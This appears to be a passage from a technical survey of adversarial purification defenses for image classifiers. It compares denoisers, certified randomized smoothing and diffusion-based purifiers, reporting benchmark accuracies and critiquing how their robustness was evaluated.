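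The drawback is the added computation. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues used ten PGD steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. Each step needs a forward and backward pass through both networks, so one weight update takes about eleven such passes instead of one. On MNIST they used 40 steps. They estimate that this kind of training usually has an overhead of 10 to 30 times.

On MNIST they also set λ to 0, because accuracy on clean digits stayed high without the last term. The objective then doesn't require the output to look like the original, so the purifier could in principle identify the digit itself and return any image that the classifier labels correctly.

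The table gives accuracy on 1,000 test pictures per attack. Where there was a purifier, the attacks went through it.

| Dataset | Attack | No defense | Guided denoiser | Adversarially trained autoencoder | Adversarially trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | None | 99.6% | 98.3% | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| MNIST | FGSM, 0.3 | 41.1% | 57.1% | 96.9% | 98.0% |
| MNIST | PGD, 0.3 | 1.6% | 1.3% | 94.8% | 97.2% |
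| CIFAR-10 | None | 89.2% | 83.3% | 63.5% | 71.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM, 8/255 | 22.6% | 18.1% | 50.8% | 52.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, 8/255 | 10.4% | 9.7% | 43.6% | 48.2% |

Under PGD, the guided denoiser was no better than no defense, while the new autoencoder kept most of its accuracy on MNIST and more than two-thirds of it on CIFAR-10. But adversarially training the classifier worked better in every test, including on clean images. On CIFAR-10, the autoencoder reduced clean accuracy by 26 percentage points, compared with 18 for adversarial training.

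The PGD figures are probably somewhat too high, because the test used the same number of steps and step size as the training. Li and colleagues also attacked a substitute network and tried the resulting images on the CIFAR-10 pipeline. Accuracy was 60.9%, higher than under the direct attack, which is some evidence that the gradients were not simply misleading.

The C&W results are harder to interpret. Accuracy was 82.7% on MNIST, which suggests that the attack stopped too early, and 0.2% on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues concluded that the training gives no protection against L2 attacks on CIFAR-10, but the 0.2% means little without knowing how far the attack had to move the images.

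### When a purifier weakens a robust classifier

*Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training* tested whether putting a purifier in front of an adversarially trained classifier adds protection. On CIFAR-10, older purifiers made such classifiers much easier to fool, which the paper calls the "robustness degradation effect".

The table shows accuracy under 40-step PGD at 8/255, with the attack computed through the purifier where there was one. One of the three target classifiers had been adversarially trained with the original method of Mądry and colleagues, and the other two with later variants, MMA and MART. JATP, short for "joint adversarial training based pre-processing", is the paper's own purifier.

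| Target classifier | No purifier | APE-GAN | Guided denoiser | JATP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' method | 43.3% | 27.4% | 7.9% | 41.7% |
| MMA | 43.6% | 29.0% | 9.1% | 41.7% |
| MART | 48.5% | 34.3% | 11.0% | 46.8% |

Adding the guided denoiser removed more than three-quarters of the classifiers' robustness. The classifiers had learned to withstand changes of up to 8/255, but a purifier can enlarge a change of that size. In one set of examples, the average L1 distance (the sum of the absolute pixel differences) from the original images was 7.51 for the attacked images and 18.68 for the purified ones. Carlini and Wagner had found that APE-GAN also moved images away from their originals, though by less.

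The paper gives two causes. One is that the attacks used in training are computed without accounting for the purifier. To test this, the researchers retrained APE-GAN and the guided denoiser with their original losses, but on attacks computed through the current pipeline. Robustness improved considerably, but the pipelines were still less robust than the classifiers alone.

They attribute the rest to the purifier's own vulnerability, which the original losses do not account for. Its training should therefore directly penalize wrong labels after cleaning, since these are the attacker's goal. The objective of Li and colleagues addresses both causes because the attack and the purifier's training use the same classification loss.

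JATP uses a more elaborate loss. Its training attack ignores labels and looks for the perturbation that most disturbs the features in a middle layer of the classifier. This is meant to avoid label leaking. The purifier then minimizes

$$-\log p_y - \log\Big(1 - \max_{k \ne y} p_k\Big) + 5\,(1-q_y)\, d_{\text{feat}} + 3\,\lVert D(x^{*}) - x \rVert_2$$

Here p_k is the probability the classifier gives to class k for the purified attacked picture, and q_y is the probability it gives to the correct class for the purified clean picture. The first two terms raise the probability of the correct class and lower that of the most probable wrong class. In the third term, d_feat is the distance between the classifier's features for the two purified pictures, and this distance has more weight when the clean picture is at risk of being misclassified. The last term is ordinary pixel error. Removing the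 pixel term mainly hurt the purifier's performance with other classifiers, while removing either the classification terms or the feature term sharply reduced robustness.

The researchers trained JATP around a classifier that had undergone another kind of adversarial training, TRADES. Under AutoAttack, that classifier scored 44.1% with no purifier, 43.3% with JATP, 17.4% with the guided denoiser and 16.4% with APE-GAN. In all three rows of the table, JATP left the classifier slightly less robust than it was with no purifier. It raised accuracy on clean pictures by about one percentage point or less. Against a white-box attacker, the owner of a robust classifier would do as well without the purifier.

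### What a separate purifier still offers

The remaining advantage of a purifier is that an owner can train it once and put it in front of several classifiers, while adversarial training has to start again for each new one. Training the purifier takes no less compute than adversarially training one classifier, since every attack step passes through two networks, so any saving comes from the second classifier onward.

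Li and colleagues tested this on MNIST. They trained their autoencoder around one convolutional network, then moved it to four others trained only on clean digits. Unlike Liao and colleagues in their ResNet test, they computed new white-box attacks on each combination. Accuracy under PGD was 94.8% with the original network and 88% to 91% with three of the others, which were also convolutional. With the fourth, which has no convolutional layers, it was 71.8%, and accuracy on clean digits was only 79.7%. The autoencoder had evidently learned to produce images that suit convolutional networks.

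Training the denoiser around three convolutional networks at once raised accuracy with the fourth network, which was left out of training, to 85.4% under PGD and 95.0% on clean digits. Li and colleagues left the same experiment on CIFAR-10 for later work. Researchers have since applied the idea of training purifiers on attacks against the pipeline to diffusion models.

### Adding noise on purpose

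Min-max training gives no guarantee, because a better attack than PGD may exist. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) avoided this problem by training the denoiser to remove Gaussian noise that the defender adds.

When a picture arrives, the program adds fresh random noise to it, with standard deviation σ at every pixel value. The denoiser cleans the noisy copy and the classifier labels the result. The program repeats this many times and returns the label that comes up most often:

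$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; \Pr\big[f(D(x+\delta)) = c\big], \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The method without the denoiser is called randomized smoothing. Gu and Rigazio also trained autoencoders on Gaussian noise in 2014, but they passed each picture through once, without adding noise or taking a vote, so their method had no guarantee.

The guarantee comes from the overlap between noisy copies of the original picture and noisy copies of the attacked one. If an attacker moves the picture by an L2 distance r, the copies form two clouds whose centers are r apart. When r is small compared with σ, the clouds overlap heavily, so the pipeline receives much the same pictures in both cases and the votes can't differ much, whatever the denoiser and classifier do. An attacker may still find single noisy pictures that fool the pipeline, but each affects only one of the many votes.

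Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter worked out the exact worst case in 2019. The vote drops fastest when the pipeline's decision boundary is a flat surface at right angles to the attacker's shift. Only the noise along that one direction then matters. If the leading label had a share p of the votes, its share after the shift is

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma\big)$$

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function. The label cannot change while this share is above one half, so it is safe for every r below the certified radius

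$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33, so the radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. At worst, a shift of 0.3 would lower the share from 99% to 87%, and a shift of 0.58 would lower it to 50%. With p = 0.9, the radius would be only 0.32. For comparison, Carlini and Wagner needed an average distance of 0.43 to fool an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier.

A slightly more general formula uses the runner-up's share as well:

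$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

The runner-up can have at most 1 − p_A of the votes. Substituting that limit gives the simpler formula, as Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) note in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*.

The certificate holds even if the attacker knows every weight in both networks, provided they cannot predict the noise. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) states this condition and explains how to use the certificate. The defender computes the radius around the image received, which may already have been attacked. If the radius is larger than the attacker's budget, the unknown original would have received the same label. Otherwise, the defender can decline to answer.

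### Training the denoiser through the classifier

An ordinary classifier does badly on noisy pictures, so its votes scatter and the radius shrinks to nothing. The usual remedy was to retrain the classifier on noisy pictures. Salman and colleagues left it alone and trained a denoiser for each noise level. They first tried the mean squared pixel error and then a "stability" loss:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\Big[\ell_{\text{CE}}\big(F(D(x+\delta)),\, f(x)\big)\Big]$$

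F gives the classifier's probabilities for the denoised image, and f(x) is the label the classifier gives the clean image. The cross-entropy ℓ_CE is small when F puts a high probability on that label.

The stability loss closely resembles the loss of the logits-guided denoiser, ‖f_l(D(x*)) − f_l(x)‖. Both compare the classifier's response to the cleaned picture with its response to the original, send the gradient back through a fixed classifier, and need no correct labels. The guided loss matches all the scores, while the stability loss matches only the chosen label. More importantly, the stability loss is used with randomly noisy pictures instead of attacked ones. Salman and colleagues describe the classifier as providing "high-level guidance". The denoisers they trained with the stability loss also left strange artifacts in the pictures, but gave better certificates than those trained on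 pixel error alone.

The usual measure is certified accuracy at a given radius, the share of test pictures that the pipeline labels correctly with a certified radius at least that large. No future attack within that radius can push accuracy below this share. The table shows results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10.

| Dataset and L2 radius | No denoiser | Denoiser trained without the classifier's weights | Denoiser trained with them | Classifier retrained on noise |
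|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 0.25 | 32% | 48% | 50% | 62% |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 4% | 31% | 33% | 52% |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 0% | 12% | 14% | 39% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 7% | 45% | 56% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 3% | 20% | 41% | 45% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 0% | 13% | 19% | 21% |

When the classifier's weights were available for training, the denoiser came close to a retrained classifier on CIFAR-10 but stayed far behind on ImageNet. Without the weights, Salman and colleagues trained the denoiser through other classifiers. They put such denoisers in front of commercial image-recognition services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, whose networks outsiders could not inspect. There, the denoisers gave better certificates than smoothing without a denoiser.

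Training an ImageNet denoiser to minimize pixel error took about nine hours on four GPUs, and fine-tuning it through a ResNet-50 took another 42 hours.

### Diffusion models as ready-made denoisers

A diffusion model generates pictures by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps. It trains on pictures with Gaussian noise of every strength, so it learns to remove the kind of noise that denoised smoothing adds. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, combined a public diffusion model with a public classifier and did no further training.

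The only adjustment concerns scale. At step t of its schedule, a diffusion model expects a picture of the form √α_t·x plus noise with variance 1 − α_t. The program therefore picks the step at which

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t}$$

multiplies the noisy picture by √α_t, and asks the model for its best estimate of the clean picture in a single pass.

Running the full sequence of denoising steps instead gave sharper pictures but lower accuracy. Each step adds a little new noise, which destroys information about the original, and the model then adds detail that was not in the original. A sampler that adds no noise did better than the single pass, but it ran the model 35 times per picture.

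Training on a wide range of noise levels improved accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a model that Carlini and colleagues trained only at σ = 0.25 gave 79.0% accuracy on images with that much noise and 16.2% at σ = 0.5. One trained on the full range gave 85.5% and 72.3%. Denoisers trained on one level of random noise can thus generalize as poorly as purifiers trained on one attack, but this does less harm in smoothing because the defender chooses the noise.

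On ImageNet, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 rose to 71.1%, from 33% for the 2020 denoiser and 57% for the best earlier method of any kind. Much of this gain came from larger networks and more data. The classifier alone had 305 million parameters and was 88.6% accurate on clean photographs. But Carlini and colleagues also tried a classifier and a diffusion model trained only on CIFAR-10, and certified accuracy on that dataset at 0.5 was still 55.7%, compared with 41% in 2020. Fine-tuning the classifier on denoised pictures raised certified accuracy to 63.8%.

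The method lost its lead at large radii. With heavy noise, the denoiser tends to add objects that weren't in the original picture. At a radius of 3, the method certified 13.1% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 23.4% for the best classifier trained on noise.

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, report what appear to be the highest ImageNet figures so far. They attribute the remaining errors to the denoiser estimating the noise incorrectly, which leaves images unlike those the classifier was trained on. Their remedy is another form of adversarial training. They use a PGD-like search to find the noise whose denoised result most confuses the classifier, then fine-tune the classifier on those images. This improves the certificates but requires changing the classifier.

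| ImageNet certified accuracy | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salman and colleagues (2020) | 33% | 14% | 6% | not given |
| Carlini and colleagues (2022) | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 13.1% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues (2025) | 74% | 64% | 56% | 29% |

The last row is based on only 100 photographs, so its figure at a radius of 0.5 has a margin of error of about nine points either way. The lead over the 2022 result is therefore uncertain at that radius but much clearer at 1.5. On CIFAR-10, Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 46.6% at a radius of 1.0. At 0.5, their 62.8% was slightly below the 65.5% that Carlini and colleagues reached with a larger fine-tuned classifier.

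### How far the guarantee reaches

These radii are small when an attacker may change every pixel. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. An L2 distance of 0.5 spread evenly over them changes each value by one-third of a gray level. Changing every value by 4/255, the limit Athalye and Carlini used when they broke the guided denoiser, gives an L2 distance of 6.1, twice the largest radius in the table.

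CIFAR-10 pictures have fewer values, so the two kinds of budget can be compared. An attack that changes each value by at most 8/255 has an L2 distance of at most 1.74. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) certified 8.8% of pictures at a radius of 1.75. The TRADES classifier kept 44.1% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, and the stronger classifier that Croce and colleagues tested had a robust accuracy of 66.6% at the same budget. Neither of these two accuracies is proven, so a better attack might lower them. The comparison is somewhat unfair to smoothing, because its certificate also covers many changes that the 8/255 budget forbids, such as a large change to a few pixels.

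Adding more noise extends the certified radius but degrades the image. With an off-the-shelf diffusion denoiser on CIFAR-10 and σ = 0.25, Sun and colleagues certified 57.0% of images at a radius of 0.5 and none at 1.0. With σ = 1.0, they certified 32.2% at a radius of 0.5 and 19.3% at 1.0. They also built a system that chooses σ for each image, which outperformed σ = 0.25 at large radii and σ = 1.0 at small radii.

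The zero at a radius of 1.0 is partly due to the limited number of noisy copies. The program can only estimate p, so it uses a lower bound that holds with 99.9% confidence. Even if all 10,000 copies receive the same label, the bound is 0.9993, and at σ = 0.25 the radius cannot exceed 0.80. Ten times as many copies would raise the limit only to 0.95. A certificate also has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, which *LipNeXt* (2026) considers too high for uses where the guarantee must be absolute.

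Certifying an image this way takes a lot of computation. Sun and colleagues needed 14 seconds on a fast GPU to certify one CIFAR-10 picture with 10,000 noisy copies, and 23 seconds with their adjustable noise. Carlini and colleagues used 100,000 copies per picture on the same dataset, which takes about two minutes at their reported speed. Returning a label without a certificate takes far fewer copies.

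Recent attempts to reduce the computation weaken or complicate the guarantee. Lin and colleagues replace most of the noisy runs with a formula that treats the network as linear near the picture. This reduces computation by nearly a factor of ten, and by up to 494 on small devices, but the certificate then depends on how well the formula predicts the real votes. Zargarbashi and colleagues train no new network and instead use the full smoothing certificate to calibrate a quicker test. On ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, the test cut the runs per picture from 2,000 to 51, and 56% of pictures passed, compared with 70% under full smoothing. It guarantees only that, on average, at most 5% of future pictures will pass even though an attack has changed their label, and the owner cannot tell which ones.

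## Diffusion purifiers trained on adversarial examples, 2022 to 2026

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* introduced DiffPure in 2022. DiffPure places an ordinary pretrained diffusion model in front of the classifier. It cleans each picture only once, while certified denoisers need thousands of noisy copies, but unlike them it gives no guarantee. Because the model had never trained on attacked pictures, researchers hoped it would work against attacks of any kind.

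Later tests that computed gradients through the denoising steps found diffusion purifiers much less accurate than earlier tests had. Researchers then returned to training purifiers on adversarial examples. This raised accuracy by up to about 12 percentage points and often helped against types of attack left out of training. But the tests handled the purifier's gradient and random noise differently, and both strongly affect the results.

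### Adding noise and removing it

DiffPure first adds Gaussian noise ε to the picture x, as the certified diffusion denoisers do, which gives x_t = √α_t·x + √(1 − α_t)·ε. On CIFAR-10 it goes a tenth of the way through the model's noise schedule. With the usual schedule of 1,000 steps, the noise then has a standard deviation of about 43 gray levels relative to the picture, whereas the usual attack changes each value by at most 8. The diffusion model then works back toward a clean picture in small steps:

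$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}}\,\hat{\varepsilon}(x_t, t)\right) + \sqrt{\beta_t}\,\varepsilon'$$

Here ε̂ is the network's estimate of the noise, β_t sets the size of the step, and ε' is a little fresh noise. This procedure is called DDPM. A variant, DDIM, adds no fresh noise, so only the initial noise is random.

More noise hides more of the attack, but also more of the picture. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, varied the amount of noise on CIFAR-10. As they added noise, accuracy on clean pictures fell steadily, while accuracy under attack rose until about 200 steps of the schedule and then fell.

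### Gradients through the denoising steps

Computing the full gradient by storing every intermediate result of the denoising steps can take more memory than a GPU has. The DiffPure paper used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient with a numerical solver and doesn't need those stored results. Other papers used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real purifier forward but replaces its gradient with a simpler one. In the simplest version, the attacker computes the gradient as if the purifier returned its input unchanged.

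Lee and Kim instead removed the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps and computed the gradient directly through this shorter chain. To handle randomness, they averaged each gradient over 20 runs, a technique known as expectation over transformation (EOT). The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. GDMP is a diffusion purifier that steers each step toward the input image, ADP is an earlier method related to diffusion purifiers, and DISCO does not use diffusion.

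| Purifier | Accuracy under BPDA | Accuracy with gradients through the purifier |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 81.5% | 46.8% |
| GDMP | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| ADP | 66.9% | 33.5% |
| DISCO | 47.2% | 0.0% |

DiffPure's accuracy was 74.4% when the attack's gradients were computed with the adjoint method. It was 63.6% under AutoAttack, the standard test for adversarially trained classifiers, but only 46.8% under PGD with averaged gradients. High accuracy under BPDA or AutoAttack is therefore weak evidence that a purifier of this kind is robust.

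### Five ways to train on attacks

In 2024, Guang Lin and others introduced adversarial training on purification (AToP), which fine-tunes a pretrained purifier to lower the classification loss on attacked images, much like the min-max training of 2019. *Robust Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2024) reports that this worked for purifiers built from autoencoders and GANs, but that generating the attacks took too much computation for diffusion models.

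Their solution leaves the diffusion model unchanged and trains a second classifier to guide the denoising steps. That classifier learns to label clean pictures correctly and to give similar scores to a picture and its attacked version. The training attacks target only the guide, which saves computation, but they never pass through the purifier.

Adversarial Denoising Diffusion Training (ADDT) fine-tunes the diffusion model. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, kept the computation manageable by having the model estimate the clean image in a single pass during training. Each training round first uses five PGD steps to search for a perturbation δ that raises the classifier's loss on this estimate. It then updates the diffusion model to reduce the squared pixel error between the estimate and the clean original.

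Diffusion models expect Gaussian noise, so ADDT reshapes the perturbation first. It draws as many Gaussian numbers as there are pixel values and arranges them in the same order of size as the values in δ. A perturbation of (5, −2, 1) and the random numbers 0.3, 0.8 and −1.1 give (0.8, −1.1, 0.3). The training picture is then

$$x'_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\left(\sqrt{1-\lambda_t^2}\;\varepsilon + \lambda_t\,\varepsilon_\delta\right)$$

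where ε_δ is the reshaped perturbation. The weight λ_t never exceeds 0.3, so the perturbation accounts for at most 9% of the variance of the added noise.

The classifier affects this training only through the choice of perturbation, but the gain in accuracy depended on it. With the DDPM purifier, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 47.3% to 51.5%. When Liu and colleagues instead chose perturbations that maximized pixel error, accuracy was 47.0%, no better than without fine-tuning.

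The Adversarial Diffusion Bridge Model (ADBM), which Xiao Li and others introduced in 2025, trains a diffusion model on a "bridge" that starts from the noisy attacked image and ends at the clean original. An ordinary diffusion model learns to reconstruct the image that noise was added to, so if that image contained an attack, an accurate reconstruction would contain it too.

Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah (2025), in *DBLP*, use a bridge of this form:

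$$\tilde{z}_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,z + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon + \frac{\alpha_T(1-\alpha_t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,(1-\alpha_T)}\,\varepsilon_a$$

Here z is a compressed version of the clean picture, ε_a is the attack, and T is the noise level at which cleaning starts. The attack has the same weight as the picture, √α_T, at t = T and zero weight at t = 0. Huang and colleagues chose the coefficient so that the denoising steps do not require ε_a, which is available during training but not when the purifier is used.

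DBLP also shortens the denoising process. It trains a network to produce the same final image from any two points in that process, and penalizes the distance between that image and the clean original. Cleaning an ImageNet photograph takes about 0.2 seconds, compared with 53 seconds for DiffPure. The training attacks are less demanding than ADDT's because PGD computes them on a ResNet-50 classifier without passing through the denoiser.

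Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *AMRM-Pure*, use a different kind of network, which learns to fill in hidden patches of a picture from the visible ones. They found that attacks disturb the network's sense of which patches belong together and make its reconstructions worse. Their purifier therefore changes the input in small steps to reduce the reconstruction error:

$$x^{s} = \mathrm{clip}\big(x^{s-1} - \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L_{\text{rec}}(x^{s-1}))\big)$$

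The stronger of its two versions uses MaskDiT, a diffusion model trained to fill in patches. To fine-tune it, Dou and colleagues first generate a set of attacks through the purifier and classifier, then adjust the purifier to lower the classification loss on that set. The printed formula for the second stage omits the purifier, presumably by mistake, because the loss as printed does not depend on the weights being trained. The paper does not describe generating new attacks as the purifier changes, which the 2019 min-max training did to keep its attacks up to date.

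### Familiar and unfamiliar attacks

The next table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the same large classifier design in every row. All the training attacks limited the L∞ distance, so the L1 and L2 attacks are types not used in training. The attack for the first three rows was PGD with 200 steps and gradients averaged over 20 runs. *DBLP* does not name the attack used for the last two rows.

| Defense | Clean | L∞, 8/255 | L1, 12 | L2, 1 | Did the gradient pass through the purifier? |
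|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, no attack training | 92.5% | 42.2% | 44.3% | 60.8% | Yes |
| ADBM | 91.9% | 47.7% | 49.6% | 63.3% | Yes |
| AMRM-Pure, fine-tuned | 93.9% | 63.9% | 65.1% | 69.6% to 75.5% | Reported, but unexplained |
| DBLP | 94.8% | 58.4% | 64.4% | 59.4% | Not reported |
| Adversarially trained classifier | 93.3% | 70.7% | 8.5% | 29.0% | No purifier |

The adversarially trained classifier has the highest accuracy on the type of attack it was trained on, but does badly on the others. The purifiers' accuracy varies much less between attack types. Training ADBM on L∞ attacks raised accuracy by 5.5 points on those attacks, 5.3 on L1 and 2.5 on L2. Defense-VAE, by contrast, lost half its accuracy on an attack left out of training. ADBM probably generalizes better because a diffusion model can already remove noise in every direction before it trains on any attacks. L∞, L1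 and L2 attacks also all make small changes to individual pixels, which strong noise can hide.

ADDT improved DiffPure mainly against L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10. Liu and colleagues tested it on the first 1,024 CIFAR-10 test pictures, using PGD with full gradients. With 20 steps and 10 runs per gradient, ADDT raised accuracy from 56.0% to 62.1% on L∞ attacks of 8/255, but only from 75.8% to 76.7% on L2 attacks of 0.5. A stronger attack, with 200 steps and 20 runs, lowered the L∞ figures to 48.9% without ADDT and 55.8% with it, so ADDT still helped. On ImageNet at 4/255, accuracy under the same stronger attack was 35.3% without ADDT and 35.8% with it. That test took about a week on eight GPUs, which helps to explain why tests of diffusion purifiers use so few pictures.

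The DBLP results are much harder to trust. On ImageNet, accuracy was 75.6% under 100-step PGD with a budget of 4/255, only 2.6 points below the accuracy on clean images. Nothing in the paper indicates that the gradient passed through the purifier, and APE-GAN and the guided denoiser achieved similar figures against oblivious attacks. Huang and colleagues also tried Diff-PGD, which accounts for a diffusion model when computing its perturbation. With a budget of 8/255, ten steps of Diff-PGD cut accuracy to 63.0%, while 200 steps of ordinary PGD left it at 74.2%. The bridge itself contributed little, since replacing it with a standard path that ignored the attack lowered accuracy only from 75.6% to 73.5%.

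Each cleaning step in AMRM-Pure uses only the sign of a gradient. A sign is constant except where it jumps, so its exact derivative is zero almost everywhere, and the purifier's exact gradient should be almost the same as under BPDA, which computes gradients as if the purifier did nothing. Yet with a smaller classifier, accuracy was 85.4% under BPDA and 62.1% under the attack that Dou and colleagues call exact. That attack must have used some other approximation, which they do not explain, and a better one might lower accuracy further.

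They also report that AMRM-Pure beats adversarial training under AutoAttack, 75.8% to 63.4%. But AutoAttack tends to overstate the robustness of randomized purifiers. Under PGD, AMRM-Pure scores 62.1%, slightly below the adversarially trained classifier's 63.4% under AutoAttack, although that classifier had a million extra training images.

### How much of the robustness is randomness

Liu and colleagues tested whether diffusion purifiers remove attacks or only make them hard to compute. They gave the attacker the exact random numbers the purifier would use, which an attacker might learn by discovering the random number generator's seed. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for purifiers that differ in how much noise they add while denoising.

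| What the attacker knows besides the weights | DDPM | DDIM | DDPM with ADDT | DDIM with ADDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.3% | 42.2% | 51.5% | 46.5% |
| The initial noise | 45.4% | 5.0% | not given | not given |
| The noise added while denoising | 38.0% | 42.2% | not given | not given |
| All the noise | 16.8% | 5.0% | 39.2% | 17.1% |

DDIM has no randomness after the initial noise, so an attacker who knew that noise could defeat it. DDPM kept most of its accuracy until the attacker knew all the noise. DDIM's failure suggests that hiding the attack under the initial noise is not the main protection, because the purifier still added that noise when the attacker knew it.

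The randomness helps because the most damaging change differs from run to run. Suppose the gradient for two pixels is (1, 3) in one run and (1, −3) in another. An attacker who knows which run is coming can change both pixels by ε and raise the loss by 4ε. The average gradient is (1, 0), so an attacker who doesn't know can rely only on the first pixel, which raises the loss by ε. Using more runs makes the average more accurate, but it still doesn't predict the gradient of any single run well.

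Liu and colleagues concluded that these purifiers have only a limited ability to remove adversarial perturbations. ADDT improved this ability, more than doubling DDPM's accuracy when the attacker knew all the noise. Randomized smoothing also relies on randomness, so doing so is not a flaw in itself, but smoothing takes a vote over many noisy copies, while DiffPure bases its answer on one.

### A purifier without randomness

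Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem in *PurSAMERE* by fixing all random numbers in advance and assuming that the attacker knows them. The purifier then always returns the same output for a given picture, so there is no need to average gradients.

PurSAMERE looks for a nearby picture that a denoiser can reconstruct well after the addition of noise. It measures this with

$$R(x;\sigma) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\Big[\lVert x - \hat{x}(x + \sigma\xi)\rVert^2\Big]$$

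where ξ is Gaussian noise and x̂ is the denoiser's estimate of the clean picture. Hoang and colleagues show that, for small σ, a low value of R tends to indicate a peak in the distribution of ordinary pictures. The program estimates R from four fixed noise samples and takes 232 optimization steps, reducing σ from 50 to 0.01. At each step it first moves to a nearby point where R is worse and computes the gradient there, which steers the search away from narrow dips caused by errors in the denoiser.

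The purifier is not trained on attacks, but the classifier is trained on clean pictures, both original and purified. Accuracy depends on how far the purifier may change a picture. With a maximum L2 distance of 2, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 91.2% on clean pictures and 48.2% under a 20-step attack at 8/255. Raising the maximum to 3 lowered clean accuracy to 85.7% and raised accuracy under attack to 69.1%. In a test on 1,000 pictures, accuracy under a 200-step attack was 67.9% for L∞, 66.9% for L1 and 63.9% for L2.

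Hoang and colleagues compare PurSAMERE's 69.1% with the 39.2% that ADDT achieved when the attacker knew all the noise, but the attacks were not equivalent. The attack on PurSAMERE ran each image forward through the purifier but computed the gradient as if the purifier returned its input unchanged. In Lee and Kim's tests, this kind of approximation, called BPDA, left DiffPure and GDMP with accuracies 35 and 52 points higher than attacks that used gradients through the purifier. An attack using the full gradient also defeated CLIPure, another purifier that works by optimization. Fixing the noise makes PurSAMERE easier to test, but a test of its robustness still needs the gradient through its 232 steps.

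### One run, ten runs or a vote

Most tests clean the final attacked picture once and record whether the classifier labels it correctly. *DiffHammer* (2024) used a stricter measure because a real attacker may be able to submit the same picture repeatedly, for example when trying to log in. It cleaned each picture ten times and counted the defense as successful only if every run gave the correct label. A purifier that succeeds in 90% of independent runs on a picture has about a 35% chance of succeeding ten times in a row.

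In *DiffBreak* (2025), Kassis, Hengartner and Yu of the University of Waterloo kept this measure but found errors in how earlier attacks computed gradients. Some rounded the time steps differently on the forward and backward passes, and others ignored the gradient through the guidance that steers the denoising. The researchers corrected these errors and attacked CIFAR-10 purifiers with AutoAttack at 8/255, using 256 images. They also tested a defense that takes a majority vote over the ten cleaned copies.

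| Purifier | All ten runs correct, DiffHammer's own attack | All ten runs correct, AutoAttack with corrected gradients | Majority vote, AutoAttack with corrected gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 22.7% | 17.2% | 39.5% |
| GDMP | 27.5% | 7.0% | 16.8% |

With DiffPure, all ten runs were correct on 89.1% of clean images, so its ordinary randomness cannot explain the low figures under attack. Voting across the runs helped considerably because the attacker then had to fool most of them with one perturbation.

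MimicDiffusion starts from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, so an attack that ignores the guidance gets no useful gradient and can greatly overstate the defense's accuracy. The MimicDiffusion paper reported 92.7% accuracy. When Kassis and colleagues included the guidance in their attack and ran 128 purifications per image, accuracy was 2.7% if every run had to be correct and 25.8% with a majority vote.

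For plain DiffPure with a single run, the corrections mattered less than *DiffBreak* suggests. Kassis and colleagues report lowering Liu and colleagues' figure from 62.1% to 48.1%, but 62.1% matches the result for DiffPure after ADDT. Liu and colleagues' stronger attack had already lowered plain DiffPure to 48.9%. Counting more than one run caused the larger drop.

Kassis and colleagues then attacked the vote as well, using a low-frequency attack that spreads each change smoothly over neighboring pixels so that noise is less able to hide it. The attack limits LPIPS, which uses a neural network to measure how different two pictures look, and has no fixed pixel budget. Under this attack, majority voting left at most 3.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.4% on ImageNet. These figures are not comparable with results at 8/255, but they show that a defense that resists three kinds of pixel-by-pixel change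 can still fail against other faint changes.

The main experiments in *DiffBreak* tested DiffPure, GDMP and MimicDiffusion, but not ADDT, ADBM, DBLP or AMRM-Pure.

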